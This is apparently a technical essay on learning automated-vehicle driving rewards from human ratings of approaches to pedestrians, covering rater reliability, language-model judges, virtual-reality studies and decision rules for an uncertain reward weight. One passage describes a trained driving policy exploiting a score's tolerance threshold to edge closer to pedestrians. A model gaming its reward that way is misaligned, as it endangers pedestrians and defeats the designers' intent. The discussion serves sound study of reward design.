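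The Rater Feedback Score tracks objective outcomes better than the usual alternative, the average distance from the path a car actually took. According to the supplement to *WOD-E2E*, Waymo replayed rated trajectories in a simulator where other road users could react, and measured collisions, progress and driving off the road. The trajectory with the best Rater Feedback Score was also the best by these measures 82% of the time, compared with 51% for average distance. This is useful evidence about objective safety, but the simulator did not measure fear.

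### Training a car on the raters' scores

Developers can also use the score as a reward. *Poutine* (2025) describes a driving program built on a vision-language model, a language model that also takes in images. After learning from recorded driving, the program scored 7.91 on Waymo's test. Reinforcement learning with the Rater Feedback Score as the reward raised this slightly, to 7.99. Xu and colleagues saw the same 0.08 gain on a separate internal test when they gave a simpler program images from several cameras.

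Later programs gained more, though partly on scenes they had trained on. In *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the score from 7.95 to 8.45 on the scenes whose ratings it trained on, but only from 7.78 to 7.91 on the test scenes, so about three quarters of the improvement did not carry over. Waymo has published ratings for the 479 validation segments only, so developers have few ratings to train on.

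Learning is also limited to the manoeuvres that a car tries. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the recorded human drives scored 8.13, and that competitive programs trained by imitation averaged less even when only the best of 128 attempts at each scene counted. Making the program try eight different driving intentions raised the best-of-128 score to 9.14. Training with these intentions then raised the score on held-out scenes from 7.681 to 8.211.

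The best published result on Waymo's hidden test is now 8.135, according to *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026), up from the 8.079 that *DriveMA* (2026) reported in May. The recorded human drives scored about the same, though probably on different scenes. The overall score averages the eleven categories equally, so a program could improve it while getting worse in the pedestrian category.

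*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that preference labels depend on raters' instructions and on how the scene is framed, and that training may overfit to a score's thresholds. The edge of the tolerance in the Rater Feedback Score is one such threshold. A car that saves time by stopping 3 m closer to a pedestrian loses no points, so any separate reward for progress would push it towards the pedestrian until it reached that edge.

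*VL-DPO* (2026) uses a vision-language model to choose between pairs of trajectories because raters are scarce. Training on its choices raised the score by 4.07% over a program that had imitated the highest-rated trajectories. In one example from the paper, the program drove less conservatively than its original version and made faster progress. The raters may well have wanted this, but a pedestrian might have preferred the more conservative version.

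### Language models as judges of driving

Language models could score far more trajectories than human raters can if they judged driving as people do. *DriveCritic* (2025) trains a vision-language model to choose the better of two trajectories, and the model chose the human-preferred one in 76.0% of test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. General-purpose models without this training did worse, and the least accurate method was EPDMS, a common score that applies the same driving rules in every scene.

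The preference labels in this test come from the DriveCritic data, where GPT-4, an earlier language model, proposed the labels and people verified them (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026, *DriveJudge*). People may accept a plausible label without thinking hard, so some of the agreement may be between one language model and another.

Sun and colleagues, at the chip maker NVIDIA, gave their own model a narrower job. DriveJudge looks at the scene and decides which of seven rules are relevant, including rules on collisions, time to collision, lane keeping, progress and comfort. Ordinary software then checks the trajectory against them. The score is a weighted average of the results, in which each rule's weight is multiplied by a relevance g between 0 and 1:

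S = Σ gws / Σ gw

Here w is the rule's usual weight and s is how well the trajectory complies with it. A car that leaves its lane to pass an obstacle can still score well if the model sets g for lane keeping to 0.

To train DriveJudge, researchers collected 33,577 two-second samples of human driving, chosen because the driver had done badly on at least some rules. Annotators decided whether the driving was reasonable in context. On a test set of 1,083 samples, DriveJudge scored a reasonable drive higher than an unreasonable one in about 79% of possible pairs. EPDMS did so in 58%. Two general-purpose models, Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4, did so in 57% and 49%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

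The results look more alike when measured by simple accuracy. About 77% of the test samples were reasonable, so a judge that approved everything would be about 77% accurate. GPT-5.4's best accuracy was the same, and DriveJudge's was 84%. DriveJudge was also 6.5 percentage points more accurate than DriveCritic at choosing between two trajectories, on the 862 pairs left after Sun and colleagues removed the ambiguous ones. Ambiguous pairs may be common in encounters with pedestrians, and this test does not show how DriveJudge would handle them.

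#### Learning to ignore a rule

The way DriveJudge learns which rules are relevant is risky near crossings. If annotators call a drive reasonable but it does badly on a rule, the training label marks that rule as irrelevant in that scene. This works well when a car crosses a lane line to avoid an obstacle. But if a driver passes close to someone at the kerb, with a short time to collision, and the annotators consider this normal, the model learns to ignore time to collision in similar scenes.

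For example, a drive scored on three equally weighted rules might get 0 for time to collision and 1 for both progress and comfort, which averages to 0.67. If the model sets the relevance of time to collision to 0, the score rises to a perfect 1 and no longer reflects the poor time-to-collision result, even though the pedestrian's experience is the same.

The judge also sees the road through the car's cameras and on a map drawn from above. In the crossing example, a two-second sample from the start of the late approach shows a car at a steady 36 km/h, and an annotator could reasonably find nothing wrong with it. The pedestrian may be frightened that the car still hasn't slowed, but this becomes clear only over a longer stretch.

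The designer could use the same technique with different labels. Annotators could watch clips of the approach, seen from the kerb and ending before the car stops, and say whether they would feel safe stepping out. Sun and colleagues labelled 10,732 driving segments, which the annotators' software then divided into the shorter samples. At 20 seconds per answer, labelling the same number of kerbside clips would take about 60 hours, which is manageable if many people share the work. However, the annotators would still be watching a screen, and the judge would learn to predict their answers even if a person on the street would have felt differently.

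## How far the answers can be trusted

Suppose a pedestrian gives a rating of −1 to the car that brakes late in the crossing example. The rating depends partly on how the approach felt, but also on how that person uses the scale, what the previous car did, whether the car could have hurt anyone, and how well the person thinks it drives. A program that fits a reward to the rating treats all of this as a response to the approach. Asking more people reduces only some of these errors.

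### Random inconsistency

People get distracted, and a borderline approach may feel acceptable one minute and too fast the next. Specialists have lapses too. Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, had three people with a background in automotive engineering review recordings of real traffic at moments when a simple emergency braking system would have braked. The reviewers were also told to flag recordings in which two road users overlapped on the screen, a sign of faulty data. Individual reviewers flagged between 50% and 97% of the 38 such recordings, and all three missed the same one.

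In comparisons, the consistency parameter β represents this kind of noise. For ratings, the usual measure is reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the approaches. If one rater's scores have reliability r, and different raters make independent errors, the mean of k raters has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Averaging ten raters can give a reliable score even when each rater alone is not very reliable. With r = 0.3, the mean of ten raters has a reliability of 3/3.7, or 0.81. Averaging keeps the real differences, which make up 0.3 of the variation, and divides the error by ten, from 0.7 to 0.07, so the reliability is 0.3/0.37, which is also 0.81.

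The formula fails if the raters share an error. Suppose that 0.2 of the 0.7 comes from a fault in the clips that makes some cars look slower than they were. Averaging does not reduce that part, so the true reliability of the mean of ten is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2 + 0.05), or 0.55, and no number of raters could raise it above 0.6. The designer would calculate a reliability of 0.91 from the raters' agreement and would not notice the error, because the raters agree about the slow-looking cars.

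A designer can measure how inconsistent a person's answers are by showing some approaches twice. The two showings need to be well apart, because people may remember their first answer and repeat it. Even then, the result probably makes people look slightly more consistent than they are.

### Different uses of the same scale

In the emergency-braking study, the reviewers answered on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. On whether the braking was justified, one reviewer gave a neutral or "somewhat" answer in 32 cases, while the other two did so in 3 and 11. That reviewer's answers were also the furthest from everyone else's on average. Some people seldom choose the ends of a scale, so the difference may reflect temperament more than opinion.

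This shows up in the data as one person's ratings all being higher or closer together than other people's. The standard correction is to subtract each person's average from their ratings, and sometimes also to divide by the spread of their ratings. If one person rates the early braker +3 and the late braker +1, and another rates them −1 and −3, subtracting the averages turns both sets into +1 and −1, so the two people agree about which approach is better and by how much.

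However, both approaches may have felt unsafe to the second person, in which case the correction has deleted that fact. This does little harm if the designer only wants to rank approaches, but it is a real problem if the ratings are supposed to set a limit on how threatening any approach may be, because that limit depends on the level that the correction removes. Having everyone rate the same few reference clips helps somewhat, but a person who rates them low might be frightened of cars rather than using the scale unusually.

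### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers often report how often raters gave the same answer. That percentage can be high simply because almost everything in the sample deserves the same answer. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement)/(disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is how much different raters' answers to the same item differ, and expected disagreement is how much answers drawn at random from all items differ. On an ordered scale, answers that are further apart count as a bigger disagreement. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means that raters disagree systematically.

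In the table, two raters label 100 approaches as safe or unsafe and disagree on ten of them.

| | Unsafe labels are common | Unsafe labels are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both say safe | 45 | 90 |
| Both say unsafe | 45 | 0 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Same answer | 90% | 90% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Alpha | 0.80 | −0.05 |

In the right-hand column, each rater called five approaches unsafe, but no two raters picked the same one. Despite the 90% agreement, anyone training a reward on those labels would learn nothing about which approaches are unsafe.

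Betschinske and Peters treat an alpha above 0.80 as strong agreement between reviewers and one between 0.67 and 0.80 as acceptable. Their three reviewers, engineers with the same training, judged 204 usable recordings by watching the same replays. Alpha ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 on whether the situation was critical, whether a collision would have followed, whether a driver would want the car to brake, and whether the braking was justified overall. Agreement was therefore borderline acceptable. The replays showed only moving boxes seen from above, which may explain part of the disagreement.

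A fifth question shows the problem in the right-hand column of the table. The three reviewers said whether they agreed with a rule-based program's classification of each event. All three gave the same answer 76% of the time, the highest share of any question, but alpha was only 0.12. They strongly agreed with most of the classifications, so identical answers were likely by chance.

The program counted braking as necessary only if a collision would otherwise have happened. In 15 of the events where it classified braking as unnecessary, at least one reviewer did not agree, and all 15 were close passes by a pedestrian, cyclist or other road user. Because most recordings are easy to judge, an overall alpha can therefore look acceptable even though people disagree about the close passes, which are the cases a designer of pedestrian rewards most needs to understand.

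Agreement can be higher. In *CoLT-Drive* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), three reviewers looked at 1,768 road images with unusual objects inserted and listed every acceptable action, such as slowing down while keeping the lane. Their lists were identical for 78.5% of the images, and alpha was 0.825. This value isn't directly comparable with the braking study's because the reviewers had a shared guide and could accept several actions, and this version of alpha counts overlapping lists as partial agreement.

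Tang and colleagues had the reviewers discuss the remaining 21.5% until they agreed. That makes sense for deciding what a car may do about a fallen tree, but it would be a mistake for feelings, because two people who disagree about whether an approach was frightening can both be right. A low alpha for feelings could come from careless answers or from real differences between people. Asking each person the same question more than once helps tell which. If a person's answers change, they are noisy, but if each person answers consistently and people still disagree, the differences are real.

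### Order and habituation

People judge a car's approach partly by comparison with earlier ones, and they get used to automated cars. In *How Do Pedestrians' Perception Change toward Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings* (Zou, Ogle and colleagues, 2024), people encountered automated cars in virtual reality at unmarked crossings, and this changed their views of the cars. People who crossed more aggressively were less likely to change their views. The experiment therefore altered the attitudes a designer might want to measure, and altered some people's more than others'.

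A small drift in ratings can look like a preference. Suppose ratings rise by 0.1 points per trial from familiarity alone, and a person sees ten late approaches followed by ten early ones. The early approaches will score one point higher on average, even if both kinds feel the same. Showing the approaches in a random order, different for each person, removes this bias on average. Repeating the first approach at the end shows how large the drift was.

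Randomising cannot correct for what participants learn over the whole session. In five of the 31 headset studies reviewed by Tran and colleagues, the car slowed down on every trial. They cite one research team's warning that participants in such a study may come to expect the car always to stop, and so step out immediately. Most of the studies mixed in cars that did not stop, which keeps participants alert.

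It is also unclear which stage of habituation a reward should reflect. Nearly every pedestrian is new to the cars when a company first brings them to a city, but after two years most will have met hundreds. A weight learned from first encounters will probably make the cars more cautious than people later need, which wastes some time. If the weight is learned from habituated people instead, the cars could frighten newcomers or depend on pedestrians trusting them too much. Collecting answers again after some months on the road seems better than trying to pick the right stage in a laboratory.

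### Crossing where nobody can be hurt

People in virtual reality know that the car cannot injure them. Tran and colleagues report that participants are more inclined to take risks and accept a shorter time before the car would reach them. Participants also overestimate vehicles' speeds, although they walk at the same speed as real pedestrians. Their greater willingness to take risks suggests that ratings and crossings from virtual reality understate how frightening a car would be on a real road.

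A direct comparison gives little support for the idea that people are less careful in virtual reality. *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (2024) had people do the same four crossing tasks at a real crosswalk and in a virtual copy. Combining several measures of behaviour, it puts the certainty that people were more cautious in the virtual version at 99.9% and 99.7% for two tasks, 72.5% for a third and 26.4% for the fourth. Perhaps people wait longer when they are unsure of what they see in a headset, and this sometimes outweighs the effect of facing no danger.

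Whether participants physically move also matters. *Investigating pedestrian crossing decision with autonomous cars in virtual reality* (2023) found that people who did not physically cross had a significantly lower critical gap, roughly the shortest gap they would accept, and felt less stress. This affects studies in which people press a button or swipe a screen. Tian, Luo and Tan asked their viewers to imagine they were about to cross, without moving. They chose video partly because earlier work suggested that virtual reality makes pedestrians too aggressive, but sitting still may have a similar effect.

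Participants' assurances are weak evidence that a simulation is realistic. In *Advancing VR Simulators for Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2024), participants generally said they crossed the virtual street much as they would a real one. Yet once they had started across several lanes, they rarely considered turning back. One explained that the task was so demanding that they forgot they could, which would be dangerous on a real street.

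People who misjudge speed in a virtual reality headset will misjudge fast cars by more than slow ones, which would distort the weight on speed. An error that shifted every answer by the same amount would not affect the weights of features within D, because those weights depend on differences between approaches. A designer can look for distortions in the weights by repeating some of the approaches on a test track and checking whether the differences between answers match those from virtual reality. Experimenters can safely repeat only the milder approaches, so the designer has to extrapolate from these to any approach that might make someone jump back.

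### What people say and what they do

At the real crosswalk in *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios*, people said in questionnaires that both gentle braking and a display on the car made them feel safer. Gentle braking also led them to decide to cross while the car was farther away, but the display affected that decision only when the car braked gently. A designer who used only the questionnaires would credit the display even when the car braked hard.

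*Wait or cross?* found a much closer link between feeling and behaviour than appears in the Warwick data. In its truck survey, perceived risk was the strongest predictor of the gap people accepted, ahead of trust and everyday habits, and people who accepted a shorter gap reported less risk. The Warwick students' ratings of a car had no visible relation to how confidently they had moved in front of it.

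The two results may not conflict. Each person in the truck survey accepted one gap, so the survey shows that people who worry more tend to wait longer, but not that one person steps out sooner when an approach feels safer. A designer needs to know the latter before treating early crossing as a sign of comfort. The survey also asked about risk after people had pressed the button, so some may have adjusted their account of the danger to suit their choice. The Warwick cars moved erratically, and many students stopped to watch them, which could have hidden a link that exists with normal traffic.

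Other studies have found that people's behaviour can run contrary to their reported feelings. In an experiment with 28 people that *Wait or cross?* reviews, participants felt less safe in a space shared by cars and pedestrians than on an ordinary road, but were more willing to accept small gaps in traffic there. In another experiment, with 55 people, those who recognised a vehicle as automated trusted it more but were less inclined to cross in front of it. Tran and colleagues think these participants may have answered the trust questions with a future automated car in mind, but decided whether to cross based on the car in front of them.

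Recording both kinds of evidence lets the designer check, for each person, whether higher ratings go with earlier crossings. If they don't, the designer can't assume that either measure is the true one, because hurry and politeness also affect when people cross. The rating measures D more directly, since D is meant to describe a feeling. Behaviour better predicts what the person will do next, which matters for avoiding a collision.

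### Who took part

A reward learned from students will reflect students' preferences, which other pedestrians may not share. All 23 viewers in Tian, Luo and Tan's study were in their twenties, and all the Warwick raters were students at one university. The truck survey had a much larger sample, but 94% of respondents held a driving licence, about 40% had worked in transport, and more than half had been in a traffic collision while walking, cycling or similar. Drivers may well judge an approaching truck differently from people who have never driven.

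A designer who knows how a sample differs from the people on the street can correct for the difference by weighting the answers. Suppose that people under 35 rate the late approach 0 on average and people 35 or over rate it −2. With the truck survey's mix of ages, the mean is −0.4. Weighting the answers to match a town where 60% of pedestrians are 35 or over changes the mean to −1.2.

Weighting cannot supply the views of people who never took part. The survey's older group began at 35 because there were too few old participants to divide it further, so giving that group more weight would mostly amplify the opinions of middle-aged people. Virtual-reality experiments need volunteers who can walk back and forth in a headset, which excludes many of the people most at risk from a car that stops late. Tran and colleagues also note that sound is important to people with impaired vision. A reward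 built from sighted volunteers' responses to what they see on a screen probably has no feature for whether a pedestrian can hear the car slowing down. The only real remedy is to recruit disabled pedestrians and run sessions in which they can take part.

### What people believe about the car

Two people with the same values can watch the same trajectory and still disagree because one of them thinks the car drives badly. In the crossing example, suppose that the penalty for a collision is 1,000 points and that braking late saves 2.5 seconds. Suppose also that a braking failure causes a collision if the car brakes late, but leaves time to recover if it brakes early. Leaving aside the pedestrian's fright, a rater who thinks the car fails once in 1,000 approaches expects late braking to lose an average of 1 point to collisions, and so prefers it. A rater who thinks it fails once in 100 expects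 to lose 10 points and prefers early braking.

The usual comparison model cannot represent this, because it assumes that people judge only what they saw. If late braking is one unit more unpleasant, the program will fit the second rater's strong preference by setting w to 10. The reward then counts mistrust of the car as dislike of the approach. If engineers later improve the brakes, the weight will stay at 10.

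Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, study this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the general name for training a system on people's judgments. In their model, the person imagines a policy that the trained system will follow. They score each action in the trajectory by its advantage, which is the return expected after that action minus the return expected from the imagined policy in the same situation. The rest of the formula is the familiar one:

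P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(H_A − H_B)))

where H is the sum of the advantages along a trajectory. A car that drives along the edge of a cliff has a high H if the person imagines a perfect driver and a low one if the person imagines a clumsy driver, because a clumsy driver may go over the edge a moment later.

#### How much a false belief can cost

Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the harm from false beliefs in a simplified setting, where each comparison covers a single action and people answer without noise. If a false belief makes someone misjudge an action's value by δ, the trained policy's expected return falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, misjudging one action by 1 point could lower the expected return by up to 100 points. The actual loss would usually be much smaller, because the bound is calculated for a car that keeps meeting the situation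 where the action was misjudged.

They then tested the idea on a grid with a goal and a cliff. The simulated agent sometimes moved at random, and the simulated labellers held right or wrong beliefs about how often. When the agent never moved at random, it earned a return of 7.92 after learning from labellers who knew this, and 3.47 after learning from labellers who thought it moved at random half the time. When it did move at random half the time, the correct belief led to a return of −7.36. The belief that it never did led to −8.45, because the agent learned to walk beside the cliff and often fell off. The correct belief did worse when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, leading to a return of 1.47, compared with 3.11 when labellers assumed it never did.

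#### The driving experiment

The human study used clips from the CARLA driving simulator. Some participants first saw a video in which the car obeyed traffic laws, avoided obstacles and overtook a slower car. Others saw the car drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other left more room for mistakes.

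People who had seen the crash video favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen the video of the competent car did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would be the more cautious in roughly two pairs out of three. The control group did not differ significantly from either of the others, so the study does not show whether the crash video, the competent-car video or both changed people's answers.

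The selection of answers deserves some suspicion. Of 259 participants, only 146 passed the quality checks, which required them to strongly prefer obviously good driving and to be extremely confident in that preference. Dandekar and colleagues then cut the groups to 46 people each and analysed only the answers given with extreme confidence. They did this to exclude careless respondents, but may also have excluded careful people who rarely choose the ends of a scale.

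It is also unclear whether the videos changed beliefs about this particular car or only made people think about crashes. After the videos, participants wrote which skills the car still needed, and a language model rated how safe their comments made the car sound. Comments from those who had seen the crash scored lower. This supports the view that the videos changed beliefs about the car, although people who have just watched a crash would naturally write about crashing. The experiment makes it likely that beliefs affect how people compare driving, but not that the effect is strong.

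#### Whether mistaken fear should count

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about a system's known limitations, or showing them clips of how the current version behaves before they answer. They warn that the clips must be a representative sample. A company that showed only its best drives would get more approving answers and learn a more aggressive reward from them.

An introductory video works for raters at a desk, but pedestrians don't see one, and a person who wrongly thinks the car may not stop is still frightened. That fear should count, while it lasts, in a reward term that describes how people feel. It should not affect the weights on collision risk, because engineers can measure the car's actual failure rate better than a passer-by can guess it. The designer can ask respondents how often they expect the car to fail, to see how much of a preference depends on that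 belief. As people gain experience, the designer can lower the part of the penalty that came from mistrust, if new answers support it.

### Averages that describe nobody

Suppose half of the people at a crossing rate a car's approach +2 and the other half rate it −2, so the mean is 0. Surveying more people only makes the estimate of that mean more precise, reducing its standard error from 0.2 with 100 respondents to 0.02 with 10,000. A reward trained on averages would score this approach the same as one that everyone rates 0, even though the second approach distresses no one.

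The formula for the mean of ten raters does not apply here, because it treats every difference from the average as an error, when these differences are people's actual feelings. A plot of the individual ratings would show two peaks, and splitting the answers by age, disability or familiarity with automated cars might show who belongs to each.

Averaging also lets a large group outvote a small one. Suppose 90% of pedestrians rate a brisk approach +2 and the remaining 10%, who walk slowly, rate it −3. Its mean rating is 1.5, so it beats a gentler approach that everyone rates +1. Maximising the rating of the worst-off group would instead select the gentler approach, which lowers the majority's ratings by one point and raises the minority's by four. That seems reasonable when the minority cannot avoid the street, but it requires a moral judgment about how to weigh some pedestrians' interests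 against others', in addition to the earlier question of how to weigh pedestrians against passengers.

Small samples make it hard to tell which group is worst off and so needs protection. If a study has 40 participants and a tenth of them are over 75, that age group has only four people. With a typical spread of 1.5 points between individuals, their mean has a standard error of 0.75. If the designer compares five groups of that size with the same true mean, the lowest will appear, on average, about 0.9 points below it by chance. A statistical model that pulls small groups' averages towards the overall mean would reduce such false alarms. But it would also weaken the protection for any group with few participants, so it is better to recruit more people from these groups than their share of the population would give. With 36 participants over 75, the standard error falls to 0.25.

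*Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* offers a useful design for such a study. It aimed to compare how older and younger people judge the same yielding behaviour, both as pedestrians and as passengers of the car. A designer could then see whether a disagreement comes from age or from role.

The car still needs a policy for pedestrians whose group it cannot identify. It might detect a white cane or a walking frame, but many disabilities are invisible, and age estimates from camera images will sometimes be wrong. The simplest policy is to give everyone the margin that the more vulnerable group needs. This is probably worthwhile if it adds a couple of seconds at a crossing. The total delay is longer on a street with dozens of crossings, so a designer might keep the widest margins near places such as hospitals and sheltered housing.

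### When reliable feelings are wrong about the danger

Even if respondents answer consistently, agree with each other, represent the local population and know how the car drives, their ratings could still be a poor guide to risk, because people can be consistently wrong about whether they have time to cross.

*Street crossing behavior in younger and older pedestrians* explains that older people decide whether to cross mainly from a vehicle's distance and take too little account of its speed. They also tend to overestimate how fast they walk. In a virtual reality comparison of 18 healthy older people and 18 younger ones, the older group crossed less safely.

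Suppose a woman has 5 seconds to cross a lane 3.5 m wide. She thinks she walks at 1.2 m/s, so she expects to cross in 2.9 seconds, with about 2 seconds to spare. She actually walks at 0.7 m/s and needs the full 5 seconds. She would rate the gap as comfortable today and again next week, and other people who misjudge their pace would agree with her. Her answers would be consistent and alpha would be close to 1, so tests of reliability would not detect an error that could get her killed.

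Judging safety by distance causes a similar error. If people feel equally safe with a fast car and a slow one at the same distance, a reward function trained on their answers will score the two equally, even though the fast car leaves less time to cross.

The only way to find such errors is to compare the ratings with something other than ratings, such as the time left when the person reaches the far side. If people feel unsafe with plenty of time to spare, the designer can make the car gentler with little downside, but if they feel safe with almost none, the designer should ignore their ratings. This suggests using people's answers only to add caution beyond what the fixed safety rules require, never to relax those rules. Some risk remains, because a gentler approach may persuade people to start crossing when they cannot finish in time.

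### Tests to run before changing the reward

The designer should choose the pass marks before collecting any answers, because a failed test is easy to excuse afterwards.

| Test | If it fails |
|---|---|
| Show each person some approaches twice, well apart | Collect more answers, or ask a simpler question |
| Calculate alpha as well as the percentage of identical answers, and look at close passes separately | Use the repeated approaches to find out whether people are careless or really differ |
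| Randomise the order, and end with the approach that came first | Estimate the drift and correct for it |
| Repeat the milder approaches on a test track | Do not use the weights of features whose effects differ there |
| Check whether each person crosses sooner when their own rating is higher | Do not use crossing decisions as evidence of comfort |
| Compare the sample with the people who use the street | Recruit the missing groups before weighting the answers |
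| Ask how often people expect the car to fail | Show representative drives, then ask again |
| Plot the individual ratings and compare groups | Report each group's result, and protect the worst-off group with a limit |
| Compare the ratings with the time people had left after crossing | Let the answers add caution only |
| Fit the reward separately to two random halves of the respondents | If the halves favour different approaches, leave the reward as it is |

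## Choosing how to drive while preferences remain uncertain, and checking it on the road

Even careful surveys leave the designer uncertain about w. Suppose the answers imply an 80% chance that w is 1 and a 20% chance that it is 5. The car in the crossing example still has to brake either at once or late, so the designer needs a rule for using these probabilities to decide when it brakes. After release, pedestrians' reactions may show that the probabilities or the rule was wrong.

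### Decision rules for an uncertain weight

The table gives the penalty for each policy in seconds, which is the travel time plus w times the unpleasantness of the approach. The late approach counts as one unit of unpleasantness and the early one as zero.

| | w = 1 (80%) | w = 5 (20%) | Average cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes at once | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Brakes late | 6.5 | 10.5 | 7.3 | 10.5 |

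Under the expected-value rule, the designer picks the policy with the lowest average penalty. The average weight is 1.8, which is less than the 2.5 seconds saved by braking late, so the car brakes late. Under the worst-case rule, the designer picks the policy with the lowest maximum penalty. The penalty can reach 10.5 for late braking but is at most 8 for early braking, so the car brakes early.

If the belief is accurate, the expected-value rule gives the lowest average cost over many different decisions. But *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that the rule is equivalent to planning with the average weight, so the car would drive the same way if the designer were sure that w was 1.8. If w is the same at every crossing, repetition does not spread the risk. Over 1,000 crossings, late braking has an 80% chance of saving the equivalent of 1,500 seconds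 and a 20% chance of losing the equivalent of 2,500.

The worst-case rule limits that loss and does not need accurate probabilities, which helps when the probabilities come from a few dozen volunteers. However, it gives the same answer whether w = 5 has a probability of 20% or 0.1%. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) and *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) both warn that the rule tends to produce overly conservative behaviour.

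In the extreme case, the worst-case rule prevents the car from ever moving. In the repaired draft from an earlier section, a trip with five crossings had a return of 55 − 10w even if the car braked early at each one, and staying parked had a return of 0. If the belief gives any probability to w = 6, the worst return from driving is −5, so the car stays parked.

Both papers discuss minimax regret as a less conservative alternative. Regret is the difference between a policy's cost and the lowest cost available for the same w, and the rule picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Late braking has a regret of 2.5 if w is 5, and early braking has a regret of 1.5 if w is 1, so the car brakes early. In the five-crossing example, if w might be 1 or 6, parking has a regret of up to 45 and driving only up to 5, so the car would drive.

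The three rules allow different amounts of delay to avoid the late approach. The car brakes early if doing so adds less than 1.8 seconds under the expected-value rule, less than 3 seconds under minimax regret, and less than 5 seconds under the worst-case rule.

#### Where zero lies

The worst-case rule can also give a different answer when the designer only moves the zero of a scale. Suppose the late approach counts as zero and the early one as −1, a unit of relief. The early braker's penalty is now 8 − w, which is 7 at worst, and the late braker's is always 5.5. The car now brakes late, although the difference between the two approaches has not changed. Expected value and minimax regret still give the same answers as before, because they depend only on that difference.

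Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore compare each trajectory with a reference. If the reference is the robot's starting state, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. In their tests, the average features of the robot's behaviour in familiar surroundings worked better as a reference. With that reference, a very uncertain car would return to its usual way of driving instead of stopping in the road.

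None of these rules should apply to collisions or the duty to yield, because the designer has already fixed how the car treats them. Within those limits, the expected-value rule or minimax regret seems reasonable at familiar crossings, where a mistake causes a few seconds' delay or a mild fright and the designer can correct it. The worst-case rule makes more sense in situations unlike any that respondents have judged, as long as the car has an acceptable way to continue.

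More answers would also help. If the designer knew w before choosing, the average cost would fall from 7.3 to 6.8, or by half a second per crossing.

### What a written reward says about untested situations

A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind, and the car later meets others. In inverse reward design, the method that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose, the car's software treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the situations they tested:

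P(written reward | true weights) ∝ exp(β × G)

G is the return, under the true weights, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in those tests. A high β means the designer is good at writing rewards.

Suppose the designer chose a reward that made the car brake late at the test crossing over one that made it brake early. With β = 1, the probability of this choice is 0.82 if w is 1 and 0.08 if w is 5, so it is fairly strong evidence for w = 1. Now suppose the reward should also contain an extra weight for frightening children, but no child appeared in the tests. The car would have behaved the same in the tests whatever this weight was, so the written reward provides no evidence about it, even if the designer set it to zero. Near a school, software that accounts for this uncertainty and plans for the worst case would make the car brake early.

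Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design with worst-case planning on a simulated robot in a grid. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the written reward was for reaching a target, preferably over dirt. The test map was 5% lava, which the imagined designer had forgotten. A robot that followed the written reward literally could drive through the lava, while a robot using the method was much more likely to go around it. The method worked even when the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each square.

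Both robots did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target. Inverse reward design now had to learn from behaviour based on the labels. Because the labels are not a simple weighted sum of the raw measurements, it was harder to infer a matching reward and how uncertain that reward was. A car could have similar trouble if its software labels everyone at the kerb "pedestrian", because the planner could not then detect that a person on crutches is unlike anybody in the tests. The experiments had no human designers, since the experimenters chose the written rewards or drew them at random. The cautious robot also avoided everything unfamiliar, including things that might have been good.

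*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) adds a way to reduce this caution over time. The system stores situations it encounters in use and, once it has a batch, asks a person which of several candidate rewards works best in each. The answers update its belief about the reward, which carries over to the next batch. Until that belief is precise, the planner uses either the worst-case reward or the average reward minus a multiple of the variance.

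In the crossing example, late braking has a variance of 2.56 and early braking has none, so any multiple above 0.27 makes the car brake early. The designer also has to choose that multiple. Liampas reports quick adaptation to new features, but only on a 12-by-12 grid.

### Finding the streets where a reward fails

Designers usually discover a bad reward when the car misbehaves somewhere new. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a way to find these failures earlier. A program keeps a probability distribution over the intended reward, searches a large set of simulated streets, and shows the designer the one that should reduce the uncertainty most. The designer revises the reward for that street, and the program updates the distribution. The method resembles choosing informative comparisons, except that the designer answers with a reward function.

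In a study by He and Dragan, 14 robotics experts designed rewards for a simulated car that had to move into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. After 10 minutes of practice, they did four rounds with each of three ways of choosing the next street: letting the program choose, taking the most crowded street, and picking one at random. The researchers then counted seven kinds of fault on new streets, including collisions, leaving the road and stopping. The program's choices led to the fewest faults on average.

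Crowded streets were less useful, probably because the experts had already dealt with the difficulties in them. On several of the streets that the program found, the car narrowly avoided a collision. These drives broke none of the seven criteria, yet the experts rated the driving poor. Such cases matter near pedestrians, where the car can frighten someone without breaking a rule. But the study had no pedestrians, and all the experts came from He and Dragan's own institution.

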